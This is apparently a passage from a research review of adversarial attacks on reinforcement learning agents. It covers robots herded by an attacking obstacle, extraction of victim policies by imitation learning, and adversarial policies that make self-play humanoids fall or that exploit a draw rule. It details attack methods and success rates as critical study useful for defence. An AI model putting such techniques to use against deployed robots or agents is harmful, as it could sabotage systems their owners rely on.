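The attacker first finds out when the victim reacts. A robot with a clear path drives straight to its goal, so if the victim turns as the attacker approaches, the attacker must have entered its detection area. By approaching from different directions, the attacker learns how far and how wide this area extends. After each swerve, the victim heads straight for its goal again, and the point where several of these straight paths meet is the goal.

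The attacker then provokes the victim from various positions inside the detection area. It records each situation, including the victim's speed and the attacker's distance and direction, together with the movement that follows. The attacker fits a function to these records using support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and so makes the result less sensitive to noise. This is in effect behaviour cloning of one skill instead of the whole policy.

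The attacker steers the victim by using the copy to compare the positions it could move to next and taking the one that should bring the victim closest to the chosen place. It then observes the result and repeats the calculation. When the simulated attacker skipped this planning and just kept running in the direction it expected the victim to take, it soon lost its influence. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor positioning and to small prediction errors that accumulated.

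The planned attack reached its target in every simulated case that Li and colleagues present. A car-like robot using the dynamic window approach arrived at a nearby target after 89 steps and 5.52 metres, and at a more distant one after 296 steps and 18.35 metres. They also designed a "hands-off" version, in which the attacker stands still whenever the victim is already moving the right way, because they reasoned that an obstacle that keeps following a robot might set off an alarm. This version took 169 steps and 6.56 metres to reach the same nearby target, although the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which type of robot it was used on.

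Whether the attack can succeed depends on where the target lies. The goal keeps drawing the victim back, so the attacker has to stay on the same side of the victim's line of travel as the goal and push the victim towards a target on the other side. A car-like victim cannot turn on the spot, so for some targets even its tightest turn would leave the attacker and the goal on opposite sides of that line before it arrived. The victim would then head for its goal. The theorem in the 2019 paper states this condition in reverse, but the proof makes the intended meaning clear. Victims that can move in any direction have no such unreachable area, but the attacker must be much more agile than they are. The 2019 analysis also assumes that the attacker is faster than the victim, observes it without error and faces no countermeasures.

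A revised version of the paper, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, allows for noisy observations and adds tests on real robots. It was published in a journal in 2022, according to the first author's project page, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots*. The attacker built its copy from 200 records. It estimated the victim's detection radius as 678 camera pixels, an error of 78, and its estimate of the goal was off by 73 pixels. The copy predicted the direction of the victim's movement with a mean accuracy of 91% and had a root-mean-square error of 160 pixels.

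This rough copy was good enough because the attacker could see how the victim responded to each move and adjust its plan. In one run, with two other obstacles nearby, the victim travelled 1,366 pixels to reach a target that was 1,130 pixels away in a straight line. In a run of the hands-off version, the attacker moved in only 507 of 1,164 steps. Li and colleagues describe one run of each kind and give no success rate, so the tests show that the attack can work on real robots but not how reliably.

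The method does not require the victim's rule to be hand-written. Li and colleagues group learned avoidance with potential fields, because a trained network also usually gives one fixed response to each situation. The 2019 simulations did not test learned avoidance, so they are evidence about regular behaviour rather than about a special weakness of learned policies. The method would need more data against a robot that predicts where moving obstacles are going, because the robot's response would also depend on the attacker's past movements.

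### Recognising how the victim was trained

Policies trained by different algorithms can behave differently even when they score equally well. Chen and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who wants a faithful copy should therefore find out which algorithm trained the victim. Their attacker does this by training many policies of its own and learning to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues worked with CartPole and with Pong, an Atari game that resembles table tennis. For each task, they trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms, the three that Behzadan and Hsu had used plus ACER and ACKTR. They recorded 50 action sequences from every policy, or 12,500 per task. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence in order, to identify a policy's training algorithm from 200 of its actions, without the states in which it took them.

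On CartPole, the network identified the algorithm correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54% for ACER to 99% for PPO, and it was higher on Pong. The CartPole figure may be too high, because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random between training and testing, so the same policy could contribute to both. In a fairer test, they also tried policies trained with different settings. Accuracy was 78% to 80% when they changed the learning rate or the length of training, and 72% when they added a layer to the victim's network.

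The attacker then trains a copy with GAIL, using the algorithm it has identified. On CartPole, copies often matched the victim's score when trained with the victim's algorithm, but rarely when trained with a different one. The attacker repeats the training until a copy scores as well as the victim, so the reported 100% match is for a copy selected by score, not the typical result of one attempt.

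### What the formal link covers

The equivalence between model extraction and imitation learning depends on two definitions. Chen and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, on any sequence of states, the copy's expected total reward is within δ of the victim's and the expected distance between the two policies' actions is at most ξ. An imitation learning method with error ε guarantees only that the distance between the actions is at most ε.

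Their theorem states that such a method also achieves extraction if the copy and the victim come from the same class of policies, ε is no larger than ξ, and the reward at stake in the actions where the copy and the victim differ is less than δ. The paper prints the inequality between ε and ξ in reverse, but this does not affect the experiments, which set them equal. The converse follows from the definitions, because any successful extraction is an imitation with error ξ.

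The theorem compares the copy and the victim on the same states, so it doesn't account for the accumulation of errors described in the first section. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and gives one point per step, and the copy differs from the victim in a single action. On a fixed sequence of states, this difference can lower the copy's score by at most one point. But if the action makes the copy fall over at step 10, the copy also loses the remaining 90 points. This matters less to an opponent who only wants to forecast the victim's next movement, because each forecast can start from the victim's actual state.

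### How close the copies came

Chen and colleagues tested fidelity by giving the copy and the victim the same CartPole states, sampling 100 actions from each in every state, and comparing the proportions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a PPO victim, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. Two sets of actions sampled from the victim differed by about as much as the copy's actions differed from the victim's. A policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm was much less similar to the victim, so the attacker had learned something from the victim's behaviour beyond what using the same algorithm could explain.

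A divergence of 0.05 is a looser standard than it may appear. With the formula as printed and natural logarithms, it is roughly the difference between a victim that pushes left 50% of the time and a copy that does so 72% of the time. A kicker who misjudged a goalkeeper by that much would see a strong habit where there was none. The copy may have been much closer in most states, but the 97% figure alone does not establish that.

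An owner can watermark a policy by training hidden responses into it, which should make stolen copies identifiable. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained CartPole victims to respond in a fixed way to five artificial states that do not occur in normal play. The copies scored as well as the victims in normal play but did not reproduce the hidden responses. This helps a thief, because the copy carries no proof of ownership, but it is a drawback for an opponent, because a copy made from normal play may be wrong about the unusual situations in which a brittle robot fails.

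Chen and colleagues also tested the transfer of attacks in Pong. They used the fast gradient sign method to compute 1,000 disturbances on each substitute policy, then applied them to the victim. Disturbances computed on a copy trained with the victim's algorithm succeeded more often than those computed on policies trained with other algorithms. PPO victims were generally harder to mislead. The comparison does not separate the benefit of imitating the victim from the benefit of using the same algorithm, because no substitute used the same algorithm without also imitating the victim.

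### Watching, provoking and operating

The attackers in these studies had very different access to their victims.

| Study | What the attacker sees | What it can do to the victim | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Hsu | Every state, action and reward | Nothing while recording; alters its observations during the attack | A replica of the environment |
| Li and colleagues | The victim's position over time | Approaches it and blocks its path | A faster robot |
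| Chen and colleagues | Every state and action | Runs it in its normal environment | An environment for training, and 250 policies of its own for each task |

The robot of Li and colleagues has the access most like that of an opponent on a football pitch. It sees the least of the imitators in these studies, but it also has the least to learn, because CartPole has only four input numbers and two actions. The humanoid described in the first section takes in 1,050 numbers and sets twelve joints, so copying its whole policy only by watching looks far harder than anything these studies attempted. However, an opponent might not need to predict the joint commands. A model of which way the humanoid turns when someone blocks its path would have only a few inputs, and an opponent could collect the data by doing the blocking.

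Provoking a victim can also produce more useful data than watching it. A policy that balances a pole well seldom lets it lean far, so thousands of steps may contain few examples of how the policy reacts when the pole is about to fall. Provoking the poker programs in the previous section with random play had the same effect. The victim's owner may notice the provocation, but an attacker who can buy or borrow the same robot can run it in private.

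### What later work changed

Copying the victim has since become a common first step for attackers who cannot read its parameters. A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), found that most methods for extending gradient attacks to such cases imitate the victim and then attack the imitation. It also describes an alternative from 2020, Robust Sarsa, which uses recorded runs to learn how valuable each action is to the victim instead of which action it would choose. Research on extraction itself has grown more slowly. Another survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that extraction attacks on policies "remain limited" compared with those on other neural networks. One newer method it covers, Stealthy Imitation by Zhuang and colleagues, copies a policy's behaviour by querying it.

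Some attackers now need less access to the victim while they prepare. In the attack on a wheeled robot in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker trained the copy and computed the disturbances without querying the victim or involving it in any other way. An earlier method with a similar aim required the victim to take part in the attacker's training.

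Recent tests also suggest that attacks transfer less reliably than the CartPole and Pong results implied. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods on simulated bodies, with and without access to the victim's policy. Without access, the attacker computed the disturbances on a substitute policy, and the results varied more from run to run. The disturbances tended to exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the victim did not share. The fast gradient sign method, which Behzadan and Hsu had used, as had Chen and colleagues, lost much of its effect when transferred on a humanoid, a walking body and a pendulum. Other methods, including the one the paper proposes, kept more of their effect, so a transfer may fail because of the attack method as well as the substitute.

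## Beating a policy without copying it, 2019 to 2021

The attackers in the previous section copied a policy to help them make it fail. An attacker who can play against a frozen policy often enough can skip the copying and learn to beat it by trial and error. Researchers showed this between 2019 and 2021 on simulated robots whose training was supposed to make them hard to beat.

### Why self-play looked safe

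In self-play, an agent trains against current or past versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and if one of them can exploit a weakness, the agent loses games until training removes that weakness. If self-play reached an equilibrium policy, no opponent could win more than the value of the game, however strangely it played. Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. But it had produced AlphaGo, which beat world champions at Go, and OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. It seemed reasonable to expect that such a strong policy would also cope with an unfamiliar opponent.

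Self-play gives an agent limited preparation because it only meets opponents that learned the game in the same way. A runner that practises against blockers that stand up and block gets no practice against one that does something else. The case for self-play also depends on the assumption that any policy able to beat a strong player will also beat a weak one. If policies instead beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent can improve for a long time and still be vulnerable to an opponent that loses to almost everyone else.

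### Making the victim part of the environment

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such opponents in four simulated games. Researchers at OpenAI had created the games and published policies for them, trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty against another, which must stay near the goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each player's network receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The eleven victim policies were kickers, wrestlers and one runner.

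Gleave and colleagues treated the frozen victim as part of the environment, as Timbers and colleagues later did to estimate exploitability. Suppose that T(s, a_α, a_ν) gives the probabilities of the next state when the attacker takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν in state s. The victim's action always comes from the same policy π_ν, so the attacker faces a problem with only one player:

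T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | s).

The victim then responds to each of the attacker's actions according to a fixed rule, much as the friction of the floor does. The attacker doesn't know this rule, but it can still learn through reinforcement learning.

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker received one reward at the end of each bout, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's parameters or internal activity, but it could play against the victim any number of times. Training took 20 million time steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. This was less than 3% of the victims' training, which had lasted between 680 million and 1,360 million steps.

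This comparison makes the attack look somewhat easier than it was. The researchers trained five attackers against each victim from different random starting points, and the win rates they tabulate are those of the best attacker. The five runs total 100 million steps, or 7% to 15% of a victim's training. The researchers had also tried 100 combinations of training settings on two of the games beforehand.

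### The blocker that lies down

The adversarial policy for You Shall Not Pass won 86% of bouts against the runner, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, moves its limbs in a way that looks random, and never stands up or touches the runner. The runner only has to go past it, but usually falls over instead.

In Kick and Defend, slides by Gleave and colleagues show an adversarial goalkeeper stopping 93% of penalties without standing up, compared with 80% for an ordinary goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, an attacker that fell over would lose at once, so the adversarial policies learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle the kneeling figure. Against the other two victims, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

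Self-play had not brought the runner and blocker to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only its own policy. Changing the blocker's policy nearly doubled its share of wins. An even better blocker may exist, so a best response to the runner would win at least 86% of the time.

Strange behaviour alone does not explain these wins. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random and opponents that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of bouts in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games. As goalkeepers they won as many as 30% to 50% of bouts, presumably because the kicker sometimes misses an undefended goal. The victims could therefore cope with most unfamiliar behaviour, but training had found particular positions and movements that made them fail. Gleave doubts that a person could easily find these by hand, because the adversarial policies don't look like challenging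 opponents.

### A runner that does better blind

To find out how the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the part of its input that describes the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a bout. They left the policy itself unchanged. Blinding the runner raised an ordinary blocker's share of wins from 47% to 78%. Against the adversarial blocker, however, the blinded runner won 99% of bouts, compared with 14% when it could see.

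The policies therefore form a circle. The adversarial blocker beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blind runner, which beats the adversarial blocker. The sighted runner had learned to respond to its opponent's position, which helped against ordinary blockers, but it kept responding when that position only misled it. An ideal reasoner never loses by having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

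Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of 128 units in each victim's network over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activity recorded against one ordinary opponent, then used it to estimate how likely other patterns of activity were. Adversarial policies produced the least likely patterns. Other ordinary opponents produced patterns almost as likely as new ones from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where their patterns looked as unusual as those produced by random movement.

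The masking experiment is better evidence of what caused the falls than the activity inside the victim's network. Randomly moving opponents produced patterns of activity in that network nearly as unlikely as the adversarial policies did, yet they seldom won. Unusual activity is therefore a sign that the victim is in an unfamiliar situation, but it does not sufficiently explain why the victim fails.

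Both experiments point to brittleness in the victim. A skilled blocker should do at least as well against a blind runner, as the ordinary blocker did, but the adversarial blocker did worse. To win by forecasting the runner's path, it would have had to get in the way, and it never touched the runner. A blind runner should also be easier to forecast, because it doesn't react to its opponent. The adversarial policy does reflect knowledge of the victim, because trial and error selected whatever made this particular runner fall, but it contains no separate model for forecasting the runner's next step.

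Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent contributes 24 numbers to the victim's input and a four-legged one contributes 15, which is consistent with attacks working better in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged body is harder to topple, and we can't separate these explanations by comparing only two bodies.

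### Retraining the runner

An obvious remedy is to train the victim against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million steps, as many as the attacker had received. A runner that faced only the adversarial blocker learned to beat it but lost its ability to play against an ordinary one. A second runner faced each blocker in half of its bouts. The adversarial blocker's share of wins fell from 87% to about 10% against both runners. The ordinary blocker won 57% of bouts against the runner with mixed training, up from 48% against the original, so even this runner became worse against an ordinary opponent.

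The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack from the beginning. Retraining had removed one failure but left others that could be exploited with the same method. The new attackers won at least as often as the old one had, and the slides report an 88% win rate against a retrained runner. The new blocker also beat the original runner 76% of the time.

The new blocker, however, lies flat on the ground and trips the runner, whereas the first made it fall without contact. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust, since an attacker now has to interfere with it physically. This would be some progress for the owner of a real robot, because the rules of a game can forbid tripping more easily than lying down. It still falls far short of the guarantee that an equilibrium policy would give.

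The experiments covered one set of games, and all the victims were trained through self-play. The victim's network also received the attacker's joint positions directly, whereas a robot that uses a camera must first work out where its opponent's limbs are. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* extended attacks on frozen victims to Go, with an attacker that could query the victim's network while planning its moves.

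### An attack with a copy inside it

Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in 2021 to improve this attack. (They are a different group from the one whose walking humanoid appears in the first section.) They argued that PPO only rewards winning and gives the attacker no guidance about where the victim is weak. Their method adds a reward for disturbing the victim's choices:

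‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖.

Here o and a are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded bout, and ô and â are what they would have been if the attacker had moved differently. The attacker gains by changing the victim's action a lot while changing its observation only a little.

To calculate this reward, the attacker has to predict how the victim would respond to a move the attacker did not make. The method therefore trains two extra networks and updates them after every batch of bouts. One predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other is a copy of the victim, made by behaviour cloning, that predicts the victim's action from its observation. The earlier attacks that this work grew out of did not need a copy.

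The copy also helps the attacker decide when it is worth trying to disturb the victim. At each step, the method keeps the part of the victim's observation that describes the attacker, weighted by its influence on the copy, and blanks out the rest. It then measures how much the copy's action changes, I, and multiplies the extra reward by λ = 1/(1 + I). This weight is close to one when the attacker's position largely determines what the victim does, and it shrinks as the victim relies more on other information.

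With this method, the attacker won about 60% of bouts in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for Gleave and colleagues' method. It reached a 50% win rate after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated version of Pong, it won 100% of games instead of 90%, and reached a 50% win rate after 1.0 million steps instead of 1.3 million.

The comparison also gives a lower figure for the original attack. Wu and colleagues report averages over eight training runs with different random starts, whereas Gleave and colleagues' 86% came from the best of five runs. An attacker who does only one run should therefore expect much less than 86%.

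Rewarding disturbance at every moment with a constant weight left the win rate at about 50%, no better than without the extra reward. Weights based on random importance scores lowered it to about 40%. The attacker therefore gained by learning when the victim was responding to it. Replacing the copy with the victim's real policy made almost no difference, so the copy was accurate enough for this purpose.

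This accuracy depends on the attacker having access to the victim's observation and action at every step. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable because both players observe the same environment and can see what the other does. That is nearly true in Pong, where the action is the movement of a paddle. But a humanoid's observations include the contact forces on its own joints, which an opponent cannot see, and its actions are motor commands, which an opponent would have to infer from the resulting movements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder without this information.

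### Rewarding the victim's losses

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the objective without adding a copy. The original attack assumes that whatever the attacker gains, the victim loses. Many games break this rule, for example by penalising both players for a draw or by giving rewards during play for collecting resources. An attacker that maximises only its own reward may then do well for itself without doing the victim much harm. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise

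V_α − V_ν,

where V_α is the total reward that the attacker can expect and V_ν is the total that the victim can expect. Because the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker's policy determines both, and a network can estimate V_ν from the attacker's own observations. The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards as they arrive, but not its observations, actions or parameters. In a game where one side's gain always equals the other's loss, the method has no advantage over the original attack.

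The new attacker improved most on the original in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. It won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original. It also did better in the robot games, where the kicker won or drew 14% of bouts against it, down from 45% against the original, and the runner won or drew 26%, down from 48%.

Guo and colleagues repeated the masking experiment, and their results distinguish three ways of beating a victim. Blinding the kicker and the runner raised their share of wins and draws against the new attacker to 94% and 98%, so these attacks again worked by misleading the victim. In StarCraft II, blinding the victim raised its share only from 2% to 24%. The original method's attacker was almost ineffective against a blind victim in that game, so the new one probably won more by playing well than by misleading the victim. In Sumo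 Ants, blinding the victim made no difference because the attacker was exploiting a rule. The game counts as a draw if a player falls from the arena without having touched its opponent, so the attacker learned to jump off. It won or drew about 88% of bouts this way without finding a weakness in the victim's policy.

Both papers also retrained their victims. Wu and colleagues retrained their runner only against the adversarial policy. It then beat that policy more than 95% of the time but won just 16% of bouts against an ordinary blocker. Guo and colleagues used a mixture of opponents, and their runner beat the new attacker 93% of the time while its record against an ordinary blocker slipped only from 60% to 59%. Training against a weak attacker gave poor protection against a better one. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the original attack won or drew only 4% of games against the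 new attack. These tests used only existing attackers, however, and a fresh attack defeated the runners that Gleave and colleagues had retrained.

Guo and colleagues briefly tested a less predictable victim, a kicker that chose at random between two trained policies before each penalty. The random choice did not make either policy less brittle, and the adversarial goalkeeper still won about 80% of the time.

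### How many bouts an opponent can get

The three attacks differ in what the attacker has to know, but all of them used the real victim as a training partner.

| Attack | What the attacker maximises | What it must know about the victim | Does it copy the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Its own wins | Joint positions and the result of each bout | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Its own wins, plus changes in the victim's actions | Every observation and action | Yes |
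| Guo and colleagues | Its own reward minus the victim's | Joint positions and every reward | No |

If an attacker can win through interaction alone, copying the opponent's policy seems to add little. In You Shall Not Pass, a copy raised the win rate by ten percentage points and saved nine million training steps. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which builds its attack around a copy, reports larger gains in some of the same games. In a simulator, an attacker without a copy could train for longer instead.

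A physical opponent cannot practise against its victim as much as a simulated one can. The papers report training in time steps, which can be roughly converted into bouts. A robot that acts fifty times a second, like the humanoid in the first section, would need about 111 hours of continuous play to complete 20 million steps. If each bout lasted ten seconds, that would be 40,000 bouts. With another fifty seconds per bout to pick up the robots and put them back in position, the training would take about 28 days without a break. The 11 million steps that Wu and colleagues needed to reach a 50% win rate would still mean 22,000 bouts. An opponent who arranged a hundred practice bouts would have a quarter of one per cent of the original 40,000, and the victim's owner would probably have noticed that the opponent's robot kept lying down.

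The attacker therefore has to do most of the training in simulation, against a simulated victim. If the victim's policy is public, or the attacker has bought the same robot and can extract its software, the simulated victim can run the real policy. Otherwise the attacker needs a copy. Training against the copy reduces the number of encounters needed with the real robot, and those are far scarcer than computing time.

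The copy would have to be unusually good, because these attacks succeed in situations that ordinary play never produces, and copies like those of Chen and colleagues can be wrong there. Attacks also work less well against a different policy, even one trained for the same game. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the strongest adversarial blocker won or drew 89% of bouts against the runner it had trained with, but 60% against a different runner. An attacker with only a hundred real bouts might do better to use them to provoke the victim with odd positions, as Li and colleagues did with their obstacle-avoiding robots, and train the copy on the responses.

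## Using a copy to forecast the victim's next move, 2021 to 2023

An attacker can also use a copy during the contest to forecast the victim's next move. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, gave an adversarial policy such forecasts and tested it in the four simulated robot games described in the previous section. The policy won twice as many humanoid sumo bouts as the best earlier attack. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the forecasts, but their experiments don't establish it. Their attacker also still needed 35 million steps of practice against the real victim. Two other groups worked on attackers with much less access, one that adapts to a new opponent within a few games and one that prepares from recordings alone.

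### How the forecast enters the attack

The attacker, the real victim and the copy all take part in every simulated bout. At each time step, the copy receives the current state and outputs the action it expects from the victim. The attacker's network receives the state together with this forecast and chooses its own action. The victim acts at the same moment, and the simulator works out the next state. The attacker's policy therefore changes from π_α(a_α | s) to

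π_α(a_α | s, ã_ν),

where ã_ν is the copy's forecast of the victim's action.

After each batch of play, GAIL updates the copy and its discriminator, the attacker learns from the results, and the program discards the batch. The attacker maximises its own reward minus the victim's, as in the method of Guo and colleagues, so the copy is the main new element.

GAIL normally learns from a fixed set of recordings. Here the recordings keep changing, because each new version of the attacker puts the victim into new situations. This makes training less stable, but it also lets the copy learn from the situations that the current attacker creates, which are the ones where the attacker needs forecasts.

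### A copy that also tries to beat the attacker

In the early bouts, the copy has few examples of the victim's behaviour to learn from. Bui and colleagues therefore built an enhanced version, which receives the reward

log D(s, a) − r_α(s)

at each step. D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action a in state s came from the victim, and r_α(s) is the attacker's reward. The first term is highest when the copy's action passes for the victim's. The other penalises the copy whenever the attacker does well, so where examples are lacking, the copy should act as a strong opponent would.

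This penalty can also make the forecasts less accurate. Suppose a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time and the kicker always shoots right. An accurate copy would also dive left 70% of the time, but the enhanced copy earns more by diving right more often than the real keeper does. This makes it a demanding practice opponent but a poor source of forecasts, because it understates the keeper's habit of diving left, which the kicker is exploiting.

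The printed algorithm also differs from the paper's theory. In the theory, the copy plays against the attacker, so its actions affect the score, but in the detailed algorithm only the real victim's actions reach the simulator. The copy can then lower the attacker's reward only by making forecasts that lead the attacker to choose badly. If the software follows the printed algorithm, the extra term rewards misleading forecasts.

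### Win rates over 1,000 rounds

Bui and colleagues ran each attacker against the original victims for 1,000 rounds. The table shows how often the attacker won. Draws do not count as wins.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | With the plain copy | With the enhanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
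| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The largest gain was in Sumo Humans, where the plain copy raised the attacker's share of wins from 36% to 73%. Draws fell from 41% to 15%, so most of the new wins replaced draws. The attacker trained with Guo and colleagues' method kneels to stay in the ring, while the one trained with a copy balances better on both knees and dodges the victim's attacks. In Kick and Defend, the enhanced copy added nine points. In You Shall Not Pass, the enhanced copy made no difference, and the plain copy did worse than no copy. In Sumo Ants, every adversarial policy won far less often than the ordinary opponent. The attackers with copies won or drew about 80% of these bouts, but nearly all of those results were draws, because a draw is much easier to reach than a win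 in this game.

With 1,000 rounds, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance variation between rounds does not explain a gap of nine points. Separate training runs of the same attack can differ widely, which could explain the gap. Bui and colleagues' appendix mentions different random seeds for evaluation but no repeated training runs, so each figure may describe a single trained attacker. The conference version, published under the same title (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023), also has conflicting figures for You Shall Not Pass. Its training curves are labelled 67% and 74%, but its table gives 58% and 67% for the two attackers with copies.

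The rival method may also have been stronger than its results in the table. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, their attacker won 86% of bouts in Kick and Defend and 74% in You Shall Not Pass. The attacker with the enhanced copy is only three percentage points ahead of those figures in one game and seven behind in the other. The Sumo Humans result is more reliable, because the attackers with the plain and enhanced copies won at almost the same rate.

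### What a forecast can add

In the paper's model, the forecast tells the attacker nothing that it could not work out for itself. The copy computes the forecast from the state s, which the attacker also receives, and from random noise that has no connection with the victim's choice. For any attacker that uses forecasts, we can define one that doesn't:

π′_α(a_α | s) = Σ_ã π̃_ν(ã | s) · π_α(a_α | s, ã),

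where π̃_ν is the copy and the sum runs over all possible forecasts. This attacker takes every action with the same probability as the original one, so it wins equally often. The highest win rate that any attacker could reach is therefore the same with or without a copy.

Any gain must then come from easier learning. The forecast gives the attacker's network a summary of the state that it would otherwise have to learn by trial and error, and 35 million steps may not be enough for that. Longer training or a larger network might provide the same advantage.

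The argument depends on the attacker and the copy receiving the same state. But in these games, neither player receives the other's joint speeds or contact forces. Bui and colleagues write that their algorithm gives the copy "the victim's current state". If that state includes the victim's private readings, the forecasts give the attacker information that it does not otherwise receive and that a real opponent would also lack.

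The forecast also covers only the victim's motor commands for the present time step, not its position half a second later. A heavy body moves in much the same way over one step whatever the commands are. Bui and colleagues call the forecast the victim's "intention" but do not report how accurate it was. Feeding the attacker random numbers or the victim's true actions in place of the forecast would have shown how much accuracy mattered. Wu, Guo and colleagues made a similar check in 2021 by replacing their copy with the victim's real policy.

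### The blinded attacker

Bui and colleagues' main evidence that the forecasts help the attacker is a test in which they set to zero the part of its input that describes the victim. In Sumo Humans, the attacker with the plain copy still won 69% of bouts, down from 73% with the full input. The win rate of the attacker trained with Guo and colleagues' method fell from 36% to 1%. Bui and colleagues conclude that the forecasts let an attacker respond to a victim it cannot see.

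But the copy still observed the victim's position and movement, so its forecasts passed on some of the information that the test was meant to hide. Alternatively, the attacker's behaviour may hardly depend on the victim, in which case it would need neither observations of the victim nor forecasts. Removing both at once would distinguish these explanations, but Bui and colleagues do not report such a test.

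In You Shall Not Pass, adversarial blockers can win without reacting to the runner. The attacker trained with Guo and colleagues' method had no copy of the runner, yet it won 65% of bouts when blinded, compared with 68% when it could see. Blinding an ordinary blocker, which has to find the runner, cut its win rate from 38% to 1%. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial blockers exploit the runner's brittleness, so forecasting the runner's next move can add little.

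The results for Kick and Defend are probably a mistake. Each of the five attackers has the same win rate with and without sight, and the same combined rate of wins and draws. Even if blinding had no effect, five new sets of 1,000 rounds would reproduce all five win rates to the nearest percentage point only about once in 2,000 attempts. Either the blinding did not work in this game or someone copied the row from the earlier table.

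Bui and colleagues also mapped the activity inside the victim's network using t-SNE, which plots complex data as points in two dimensions. Attackers with a copy of the victim produced activity in different regions of the map than attackers without one. They may have found different weak points in the victim, but the map does not show whether the forecasts helped them do so.

### When the victim's policy changes

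An attacker trained against one version of a victim may later face a different one. Bui and colleagues illustrate the danger with rock-paper-scissors. If the victim always plays rock during training, the attacker learns to always play paper, and then loses every time if the victim switches to scissors.

For smaller changes, they prove a bound. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the divergence between the old and new policies is at most ε in every state, the total reward that the best attacker can expect changes by at most

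γ · √(2 ln 2) · R · √ε / (1 − γ)².

Here R is the largest possible difference between the two players' rewards in one step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less.

The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, so a small enough change in the victim does little harm to the attacker. At common settings, however, it guarantees nothing. Take γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, which is roughly the divergence between a goalkeeper that dives left 56% of the time and one that does so 50% of the time. The bound is then

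0.99 × 1.177 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,166.

With these settings, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 or fall below −100, so no change in the victim can alter it by more than 200. The difference is guaranteed to stay below 10 only if the goalkeeper's habit shifts from 50% to no more than about 50.05%.

The bound also describes an attacker that retrains for the new victim. The same proof covers an attacker that keeps its old policy, but the bound is just as loose. Another theorem limits how much a copy's training score changes when the copy is trained with one version of the attacker and then used with another. Its bound has the same (1 − γ)² in the denominator and a larger constant, and it does not limit the error in the copy's forecasts.

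### Retraining the victims

Bui and colleagues retrained the victims for 10 million steps against a mixture of an ordinary opponent and an adversarial one. After retraining with the enhanced-copy attacker, the kicker beat that attacker 91% of the time, up from 10%, and the runner beat it 88% of the time, up from 33%. After retraining with Guo and colleagues' attack instead, the kicker beat the enhanced-copy attacker only 52% of the time and the runner only 58%.

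The kicker and runner also improved against ordinary opponents, the kicker from 71% to 87% and the runner from 62% to 72%. The retrained runners in the previous section had all become slightly or much worse against such opponents. The humanoid wrestler's share of wins against the enhanced-copy attacker rose from 14% to 41%, and half of its bouts now ended in draws. The four-legged wrestler did not improve against that attacker, and its share of wins against an ordinary opponent fell from 44% to 33%.

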